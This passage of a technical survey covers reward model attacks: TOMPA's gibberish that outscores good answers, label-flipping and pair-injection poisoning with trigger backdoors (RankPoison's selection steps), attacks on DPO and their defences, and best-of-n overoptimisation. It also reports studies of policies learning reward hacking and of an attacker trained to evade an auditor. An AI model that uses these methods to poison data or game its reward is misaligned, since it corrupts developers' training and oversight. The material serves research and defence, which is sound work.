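Language models process text as numbered tokens, and each family of models has its own numbering. Normally, software converts the attacker's tokens to text, then splits that text into the reward model's tokens. TOMPA skips this step and passes the numbers straight to the reward model. A number that stands for a common word in the attacker's vocabulary may stand for a piece of computer code in the reward model's, so the attacker's sensible sentence reaches the reward model as a jumble. Each number always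 maps to the same reward model token, so the attacker can learn which of its tokens lead to high scores.

The attacker learns from the scores alone. It needs no gradients, second reward model or examples of successful attacks. For each prompt, it writes eight responses, and the training algorithm converts their scores $r_1, \dots, r_8$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

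Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable. Only relative scores matter, so a response that scores −16 when the others score −18 contributes as much to the attacker's training as one that scores 42 when the others score 40. The attacker can therefore improve even if its scores start out very low.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, going through the set ten times and scoring about 800,000 responses. They tested each attacker on 100 other prompts. The targets were two eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. One was built from Llama 3.1 and ranked first on RewardBench 2, and the other was built from Qwen3 and ranked sixth. The table gives average scores from the first version of the paper.

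| Response | Llama-based target | Qwen-based target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Attacker before training | about −17 | about −15 |
| Attacker after training | 33.6 | 16.9 |

On each target, the gibberish scored about twice as high as GPT-5's answers, and 98.0% of the attacker's responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

Both reward models gave random tokens low scores, and the attackers' initial responses scored even lower, so the attackers needed training to find bad responses that scored highly. The attacker trained against the Llama-based model settled on a narrow set of these. Its eight responses to a prompt typically scored between about 32 and 35, so drawing more responses would hardly have changed the success rate.

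The exceptions differ between the two targets. The winning responses against the Qwen-based model repeated scraps of several human languages and of code. The first version's responses against the Llama-based model consisted largely of reserved tokens, which a language model's developers set aside for special uses and which don't appear in ordinary text. The mapping probably encouraged this, because Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's and Zhang and colleagues replaced every token number beyond the end of Llama's list with the last number on it. A reward model has had little chance to learn what reserved tokens mean, and a developer could reject any response that contains them. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss because its fragments are ordinary tokens in an absurd arrangement.

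Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of length by cutting the responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and scoring what was left. Below 1,024 tokens, both targets gave low or negative scores. The Llama-based model's score was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens but rose above 30 at the full 2,048, although the last 256 tokens looked much like the rest.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure of the reward model on long inputs. The attacker's training could also contribute, because only complete responses were scored and nothing rewarded making the first 1,792 tokens score well by themselves. Cutting the text also changes the last token, whose hidden state the scoring head reads. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have stopped these responses, but an attacker trained under that limit might have found shorter ones that also scored highly.

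### What an ordinary policy could find

Like TOMPA's attacker, a policy in RLHF learns from scores alone, and TOMPA uses a standard training algorithm and learning rate. But an ordinary policy starts from fluent answers, and its output goes to the reward model as text. To reach TOMPA's gibberish, it would first have to produce versions that are only partly optimised or a few hundred tokens too short. These score below a normal answer, so training would make them less likely. TOMPA's attacker didn't have this problem because its competing responses were all nonsense.

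The attacker also had to search for a long time despite its head start. Against the Llama-based model, its average score rose slowly for the first 500 steps, or about 256,000 responses, whereas an entire RLHF run by Tamber and colleagues used roughly 330,000. The KL penalty would also make it harder for an ordinary policy to write such improbable text.

TOMPA is therefore strong evidence that a leading reward model can score meaningless input far above a good answer, but weak evidence that normal training would lead a policy to that input. Adv-RM is somewhat closer to normal training because its attacker writes ordinary text, but the attacker is rewarded for low quality, whereas a normal policy gains from low quality only if it happens to score well. Bukharin and colleagues' comparison shows that this difference matters. Their over-optimised policy had no reward for low quality, and people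 judged only 18% to 24% of its attacks successful, even though it began from a similar chatbot and was trained on the target's score for far too long. In the artificial setting, the rate was 1.3% by the strict criterion. Many of the policy's responses were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

Beigi and colleagues' Hacker falls between these cases. It receives the reward model's score and a bonus for avoiding detection by the Auditor. A KL penalty keeps its writing close to normal, but it still learned to exploit the reward model in readable text. The effects of its training also carried over to another kind of task, whereas Adv-RM's tricks rarely worked on another reward model. A Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tests agreed with mistaken users more often, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%.

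If the reward model is weak enough, a policy can learn to produce bad responses that score highly without remapped tokens or a reward for bad answers. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on maths problems, using only the scores of process reward models as its reward. Its output remained natural text and earned nearly perfect scores, but fewer than 4% of its answers were correct. Process reward models learn to recognise sound reasoning steps rather than general human preferences, so the same collapse might not happen in ordinary RLHF.

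## Tampering with the preference data

The attacks described so far search for text that an already trained reward model scores wrongly. An attacker who can alter the preference data can choose the model's errors before training starts. Preference data is an easy target because there are no definitive correct labels to check it against, so a strange label could be an attack, an unusual opinion or a careless mistake.

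### What an attacker can change

Label flipping means swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in existing pairs without changing the text. The attacker needs control over some of the annotators' answers. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an attacker could gain this control through fake accounts on crowdworking sites, malware on annotators' devices or bribes. Each of these methods limits how many labels one attacker can flip.

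Adding pairs gives the attacker more freedom, because they also write the prompt and both responses. But they need a way to get the pairs into the dataset, such as contributing to a public collection that developers later download. Developers often merge such collections. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 700,000 pairs that combines at least eight of them.

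A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. An attacker can plant one by flipping or adding only preference pairs whose prompts contain the trigger. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) outlines a version in which a few poisoned examples train the reward model to give distorted scores when the trigger is present, and later training passes the effect on to the policy. The trigger also has to appear in prompts once the system is in use. Ordinary users will set it off if it is a common word. An attacker who chooses a rare string instead has to insert it into the training prompts, which an annotator can't do, and then type it again later.

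### A flipped label in the Bradley-Terry loss

A pair with margin $m$ has a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$. Flipping the label changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The slopes of the two losses are

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = \sigma(m)-1, \qquad \frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big] = \sigma(m).$$

In the earlier example, a flip changes the slope from −0.18 to +0.82. Training moves against the slope, so the margin narrows much faster than it would have widened. The two slopes differ by exactly 1 whatever the margin, and the attacks on DPO exploit this.

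Scattered flips do little damage to the ranking. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish one pair from another within a group, and the group's labels all agreed until an attacker flipped a share $p$ of them. The margin that minimises the loss is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 2.94 for 5% flips and 0.85 for 30%. The order reverses only when the attacker has flipped more than half of the labels.

Flips concentrated on a rare feature are far more effective. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 pairs, one response has bold text and the other doesn't, and that the bold response wins ten times. Flipping eight of its ten losses, which changes 0.8% of all the labels, gives it 18 wins out of 20. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the reward model learns a bonus for bold text of $\log(18/2) \approx 2.2$, enough to overturn the margin of 1.5 in the earlier example. If the responses instead differ in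 length in all 1,000 pairs and the longer one wins half the time, flipping eight of its losses produces a bonus of only about 0.03. Honest data can also teach a reward model such shortcuts, but an attacker can choose which one it learns.

### Flipping labels so that longer answers win

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, chose length as their target because many companies charge for language models by the token. Their method, RankPoison, selects the labels to flip in three steps:

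1. Find the pairs in which the shorter response won.
2. Score them with a reward model trained on clean data, and keep those with the smallest margins, up to 25% of the dataset.
3. Flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The second step hides the attack by flipping labels on pairs whose two responses have similar scores. Flipping a label changes the loss on that pair by exactly the size of the gap between the two scores, so these flips have the least effect on how the reward model scores other responses.

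The data was a public set of 330,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness, so 5% is roughly 16,500 labels. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on it, then used that model to train a policy based on LLaMA-7B. The random flips in the table also came only from pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

| Flipped labels | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean policy's | Average length (tokens) | Harmful answers |
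|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| 5%, random | 57.1% | 73.5 | 13.7% |
| 5%, RankPoison | 73.1% | 85.6 | 9.9% |
| 5%, RankPoison without step 2 | 82.4% | 116.1 | 16.7% |

The poisoned reward model scored the longer response higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5% for the clean one. The attack mostly removed a mild tendency to score short answers higher, which was enough to make the policy's answers a third longer.

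To create a backdoor, the researchers flipped only pairs whose question began with "How". On such questions, the reward model scored the longer response higher 64.8% of the time, up from 32.9%, and its behaviour on other questions barely changed. The policy's behaviour did change on other questions, which inspecting the reward model alone would not have revealed. The policy gave longer answers than the clean policy to 70.2% of "How" questions and 54.4% of the others, and harmful answers to the others rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

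RankPoison needed to flip at least 3% of the labels to work, and failed at 1%. Its second step also requires a clean reward model, which the researchers acknowledge a real attacker would struggle to get.

### Promoting a single response

Wu, Wang and colleagues had the narrower goal of making one target response outscore the others. In their simplest attack, they find preference pairs whose rejected response resembles the target and flip the labels. To make the task hard, they targeted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest.

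On a 30,000-pair version of the harmlessness data, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate. The opposite attack, which pushes the highest-scoring response to the bottom, had the same success rate. These rates are high mainly because the dataset has relatively few distinct prompts and responses, so many pairs contain exact or near copies of the target. The researchers ran the language-model experiment only once.

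The same methods needed many more flips on other data. On product reviews, flipping 1% of the preferences gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and flipping 5% gave 100%. In three simulated robot tasks, flipping 10% gave success rates from just over 50% to about 90%. The 0.3% figure comes from a repetitive dataset, so there is little reason to expect it from one where every response is different.

The poisoned reward model affected a policy's choices. The policy picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time after 1% of the preferences were flipped, and 99% of the time after 5% were flipped.

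Existing defences hardly helped on the language-model data. One removed statistical outliers, and another trained a reward model, discarded the pairs with the highest loss and trained again. The second relies on poisoned pairs being hard to fit. But flipped labels that all involve copies of one response are consistent with each other, so a reward model can probably fit them easily. Accuracy on held-out pairs also barely changed, so the usual check of a reward model would not reveal the attack.

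### Adding pairs that favour a format

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added pairs instead of flipping labels. They took responses with bold text or lists, made a copy of each without the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as chosen. No single pair looks like an attack, since many readers would agree with the label.

They mixed these pairs into a filtered version of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured the bias with 200 test pairs for each format, where the two responses in a pair differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model should favour the formatted response about 50% of the time.

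| Added pairs | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each figure comes from a reward model trained with added pairs for that format only. The researchers had first deleted every pair containing the format, which made the attack easier because the added pairs were then the only examples of it. In a normal dataset, where about 30% of responses contain lists, the same number of added pairs would presumably have a smaller effect.

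The bias grew when the researchers trained policies on the reward models' scores. Most of these runs used a reward model trained on data with 0.7% bold and 1.4% list pairs, which is more than 1% in total, but two runs stayed below 1%. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, in which the reward model labels the policy's newest responses, increased both formats more than a single round of DPO did. In a separate experiment, DPO increased both formats even with the reward model trained without added pairs, so part of the growth in formatting can occur without an attacker.

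Deleting every pair with a suspicious format removed 57% of the unfiltered data and made the reward model less accurate. A better approach was to train two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalise any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or number of list items. This cut the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little change in accuracy.

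### Choosing which labels to flip in DPO

DPO uses the same loss as reward model training on the same kind of preference pairs, though it has no separate reward model to poison. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how an attacker could steer DPO to a chosen policy. They assume a log-linear policy, in which each response has a fixed list of features $\psi$ and its probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. Training changes only the weights.

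Under this assumption, flipping one label always adds the same vector to the gradient of the loss:

$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_c)-\psi(x,y_r)\big).$$

Flipping a preference label changes the training gradient by the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, because the derivatives of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the margin under the two labels always differ by 1. The attacker computes the gradient $g^\dagger$ that the clean data would produce at the target policy, then looks for flips whose gradient changes add up to $-g^\dagger$. The total gradient at the target is then zero, so training settles there.

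Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the flip that best matches what remains of the gradient, often comes close. If the features have length at most 1, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips to cancel the gradient exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 10, that is 50. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. A dataset that fails these conditions may still be safe, because the conditions are stricter than necessary.

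The experiments test whether the methods can find the right flips more than whether the attack would work in practice. The researchers picked a set of flips, calculated the policy it would produce and checked whether their methods could recover the set. On 50 pairs of Reddit responses, both methods found all seven flips. The largest test on real data used 401 pairs, and none of the experiments fine-tuned a language model. An attacker can't calculate a flip's effect on the gradient once in advance for a full network, because that effect changes as the features change during training.

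### Defending DPO against flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same property for defence. Flipping a pair's label reverses the direction of its vector but doesn't change the length, so a developer can calculate how much damage each pair could do without knowing which labels are false. The paper's method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the longest vectors. A softer version gives those pairs less weight, and both versions can include a penalty for moving far from the reference model.

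The guarantee limits how far the result of training on the attacked data can be from the result of training on clean data. It covers any attack, as long as the developer's $K$ is at least the true number of flips, but only for log-linear policies whose weights stay within a bounded region. The limit includes the harm from deleting good pairs, so it can be loose.

In the main test, the researchers flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 Reddit pairs, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better.

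| Method | Random flips | Flips on the longest vectors | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K does best in the second column because that attack flips exactly the pairs Trim-K deletes. The targeted attack flipped pairs based on direction as well as length, and Trim-K deleted only 42% of them. Against this attack, trimming alone did worse than no defence. The noise correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it does best against random flips and worst against flips an attacker selects. WDPO, an older method designed for shifts in the data, scored 0.103 on the targeted attack, slightly better than any version of Trim-K.

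With fewer flips, the defence can shift the policy more than the attack does. In smaller tests on three datasets, 5% targeted flips moved ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015, while Trim-K with the penalty ended up 0.024 to 0.039 away from the clean policy. All these policies were small models on top of frozen text features, with at most eight hidden units. How well the defence would protect a fine-tuned language model is unknown.

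### When a small share is enough

Theory suggests that poisoning a preference dataset should take many added or altered pairs. According to Yang and colleagues, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the number of pairs an attacker must add to mislead offline training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The lower bound on flipped labels grows similarly, since doubling the data roughly doubles the gradient the attacker has to cancel.

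This is consistent with the small percentages, because a requirement that grows in proportion to the data is a fixed share of it. The size of that share depends mainly on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to promote one response or format has to overcome only the few honest pairs that bear on it, while one who wants to replace the whole policy has to overcome nearly all the honest pairs. In Yang and colleagues' smaller tests, where the goal was to reverse everything the policy had learned, flipping 5% of the pairs left 67% to 70% of the gradient uncancelled, and flipping 30% still left 10% to 17%.

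The attacker also has to do more to change what the policy writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make a model criticise AI whenever it came up in a prompt. The attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Learning to rank critical responses higher only partly taught the models to write them. Basic DPO also has no poisoned reward model that could keep pushing the policy towards such responses throughout training.

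Which data an attacker can access matters as much as the percentage they corrupt. In a team of 40 annotators who share the work equally, one dishonest annotator supplies 2.5% of the labels. That exceeds the 0.3% in the most extreme result, but RankPoison and the greedy attack on DPO both choose the most useful flips from the entire dataset, while an annotator sees only their own batch. When Wu, Wang and colleagues limited their attacker to part of the data in the robot and Atari tasks, success fell fairly slowly, but they did not repeat that test on language data. Someone who contributes pairs to a public collection isn't limited to an assigned batch, since they can write every pair they submit to suit their goal.

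## What happens when the best of n responses is selected

A reward model can do harm only when its scores are used. Best-of-$n$ selection is the simplest way to use them, and it returns only responses that the policy could have written without selection. A larger pool size $n$ lets it reach rarer responses.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's responses is poor but gets a higher reward model score than any good response. A pool of 64 responses contains at least one of these 6% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. Whenever a pool contains one, a poor response is selected. Larger pools contain more good responses too, but that benefit levels off. If one response in 20 is excellent, a pool of 64 already includes one 96% of the time. Going from 64 to 1,000 can add only 4 percentage points to the chance of including an excellent response, while it adds 57 points to the chance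 of including an overrated one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selecting the highest-scoring of n responses to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

### Quality at each score quantile

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on an exact formula linking pool size to quality, and credits Khalaf and colleagues with the groundwork. Let a response's quantile $u$ be the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score below it, so a response at $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of them. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at that quantile.

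A response at quantile $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ responses all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$. The expected quality of the selected response is therefore

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

With $n = 1$, every quantile has equal weight. With $n = 64$, the top 1% of scores has 47% of the weight.

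Suppose $Q(u) = u$, so that quality rises steadily with the score, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. The integral then gives

$$V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\, 0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

| Pool size | Quality if the top 1% were sound | Quality with a worthless top 1% | Chance of selecting from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 10% |
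| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

Quality peaks at $n = 9$ and $n = 10$, which give exactly the same value. It starts to decline long before $n = 100$, where the pool would contain one worthless response on average. By this peak, extra responses add little. Even if the top 1% were sound, the tenth response would raise quality by only 0.009.

This defect barely lowers pairwise accuracy. For two randomly drawn responses, the reward model gets the order wrong only if exactly one of them is in the top 1%, which happens about 2% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore 98%, far better than any real reward model's, yet best-of-256 returns a worthless response 92% of the time. A reward model that misorders many middling responses could select better ones, provided that quality keeps rising with score, up to the highest scores.

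The formula uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect the result. Gui and colleagues also prove that expected quality can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and that expected quality has no more turning points than $Q$. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that expected quality has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, but a change to the example shows that this is false. If the top-scoring 0.001% of responses were perfect instead of worthless, expected quality would peak at $n = 10$, fall to about 0.01 at $n = 1{,}000$ and approach 1 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. A search that stops at the first decline finds the best $n$ only if $Q$ has a single peak.

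A test on a limited pool can't rule out problems in a larger one. If a defect affects only the top 0.01% of scores, it changes expected quality at $n = 64$ by at most 0.6% of the quality range, which is too little to detect in most experiments.

### What an extreme score reveals

Whether $Q$ falls at the highest scores depends on why responses get those scores. A response may score highly because it is good or because the reward model made a large error in its favour. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. In that case, whether $Q$ falls depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

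Suppose half the responses are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). The table gives the probability that a response with a particular score is good, for three error distributions of scale 1.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
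| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A bad response needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a good one needs an error of only 9. Under a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly good. Under a Laplace distribution, the smaller error is only 2.7 times as likely, and that ratio is the same at every high score. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces occasional enormous errors, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as one of 10. The ratio approaches 1 as scores rise, so a very high score barely helps distinguish good responses from bad ones.

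Larger pools raise the winning score, so the selected response falls lower in the table. With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving as the pool grows, but more and more slowly. With Laplace errors, it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average quality of a randomly chosen response. Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems in training with a KL penalty.

In simulations with pools of up to 512 responses, Gui and colleagues varied the correlation between score and true quality. With very heavy tails, quality peaked at $n = 12$ when the correlation was 0.5 and at $n = 32$ when it was 0.95. More accurate scores delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With tails only slightly heavier than Gaussian, quality was still rising at $n = 512$. In theory, quality eventually returns to the average, but the pools required may be too expensive to generate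 in practice.

The reassuring Gaussian result fails if errors are larger on bad responses than on good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. For Gaussian scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. If correct responses (subscript $c$) have the higher mean but wrong ones ($w$) have the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up at about

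$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means one unit apart, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the spreads are 1 and 1.5, and about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. The formula is only a rough guide to the $n$ at which quality starts to fall, because a small error in measuring the spreads can change the result by a factor of hundreds.

Uneven errors, unlike heavy-tailed ones, can make selection worse than picking at random, because the highest scores come mainly from bad responses. Gui and colleagues simulated this with true quality spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. In four of six settings, the quality of the selected response declined at some point as the number of responses grew to 512. The largest fall was 1.94, which is more than the distance from the average to the best possible quality (1.73), so selection in that setting must have ended up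 worse than picking at random. In another of the four, quality declined even though the score ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

### Gao and colleagues' measurement of the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the experiment that established the pattern for language models. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters to supply the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of them for training. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy's responses against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ selection in some runs and reinforcement learning in others.

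They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-$n$, this follows from the pool size:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

It is 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Writing $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and setting the gold reward of the original policy to zero, they found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

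The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Broadly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how fast the proxy's errors undo it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the curve falls slowly as $n$ increases. A curve that peaked at $n = 32$ would not return to zero until $n$ reached about 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

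Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also fit the results of a later experiment that went up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$ and lost less to overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

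They also proved that adding independent Gaussian noise to a Gaussian gold reward could not have caused the decline, which agrees with the later work on error tails. They attributed most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxies had been trained on.

The gold reward was itself a reward model. If its scores rose with length as much as the proxies' did, a needlessly long answer counted as an improvement. Human annotators are also less consistent than the gold model, which always gives the same input the same label. Both simplifications probably make the decline look milder than it would if people judged the responses.

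### Evidence from problems with checkable answers

Maths and coding problems don't need a gold reward model, because an answer key or a program can check each response. Gui and colleagues used public data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, with 32 responses per prompt from four chatbots. They compared 13 reward models on maths, science, general knowledge, coding and precise instructions, a total of 65 combinations of reward model and task.

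In 59 combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were correct more often than the pool as a whole. The six exceptions were all in coding.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy on coding | Best pool size | Correct answers lost by $n = 32$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
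| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise and fall. With four of the others, the best policy was not to select. The six models ranked programs about as well as a coin toss, or worse, so an ordinary accuracy test would have found the problem. In the worked example, by contrast, the reward model has excellent accuracy but a hidden defect among its highest scores. The wrong programs that scored highly were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often came with documentation and explanatory text.

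The outcome also depended on which model wrote the responses. Eurus's top-scoring responses were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. A pool size that is safe for a reward model with one policy may therefore be harmful with another.

In a separate test with 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, four reward models showed no clear decline in performance as $n$ grew on two sets of maths problems. A decline appeared only when the researchers removed the question and presented the answer as the user's message. The Tulu 3 reward model then did best at $n = 4$ and lost 6.0 points by $n = 256$. Performance did not decline significantly when a placeholder replaced the question and the normal chat format remained, so the unusual format caused at least part of the decline.

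Two other studies found declines more readily. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 responses to each problem and six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2. That benchmark had predicted best-of-16 results well, but accuracy still fell at large $n$ in some settings. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, which can let an incorrect response get the top score when $n$ is large.

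In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an older OpenAssistant reward model to select among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 79.3% at the best pool size to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also declined with two small Skywork-V2 reward models, including the 1B model. Gui and colleagues had found no clear decline with the 1B model on the same kind of problem, but they used a different policy and half the maximum pool size. Declines look rare in pools of 32 from common chatbots, but that finding does not extend to reward models in general.

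Averages can hide declines on particular tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 actions at a time in simulation and deliberately built errors into the program that scored them. Over 60 tasks, the share of attempts completed safely rose from 43.8% with one proposal to 47.0% with 75. An accurate scorer would have raised it to 49.8%. But on a few tasks chosen to illustrate the problem, having more proposals led to fewer safe completions when the scorers were flawed. In one, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75, though there were only ten attempts for each figure.

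In the same study, filtering out every action that the scorer predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. The number of unsafe actions selected still rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75, because the scorer had wrongly predicted all of them to be safe.

### Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

If the top score is unreliable, a system can choose the top response less often. Soft best-of-$n$ selects response $i$ at random with probability

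$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is its score. With $\lambda = 0$, every response is equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-$n$. For three responses that score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, $\lambda = 2$ gives probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%.

Selecting by raw score offers little protection against an extreme scoring error. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26 points would still be selected over them practically every time at $\lambda = 2$. Replacing each score with its quantile limits the advantage any response can have, and Khalaf and colleagues do this in HedgeTune, their method for choosing $\lambda$ or $n$.

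HedgeTune needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It estimates how true quality varies with the quantile, then looks for the setting at which a small increase in optimisation neither helps nor hurts. For best-of-$n$, that means solving

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the worked example, the solution is $n \approx 9.5$, which agrees with the table. The true scores can come from a stronger model or a slower judge, but HedgeTune will inherit any mistakes that the judge shares with the reward model.

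Soft selection does not separate the good high-scoring responses from the bad ones. In the worked example, with a very large pool and the best $\lambda$ (about 10.5), it reaches an average quality of 0.81 and selects a worthless response about 10% of the time. Plain best-of-n does equally well with ten responses. But a system that already draws a large pool loses much less quality with soft selection than with plain best-of-n.

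Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a proxy that was accurate except in the top 5%, where they reversed the order. From about $n = 50$, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$. In a more realistic test, they trained very small reward models (44 million parameters) on labels from a larger one, with 12,600 responses to each prompt. When quality rose and then fell as $n$ increased, a well-chosen $\lambda$ kept it at its peak. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best choice was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the reward model.

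The gains were modest in the robot simulations. With 75 proposals, the best soft settings that Khattar and colleagues tried raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% for one type of scoring error, from 48.7% to 53.0% for another and from 44.5% to 45.8% for the third. No single setting was best for all three types.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

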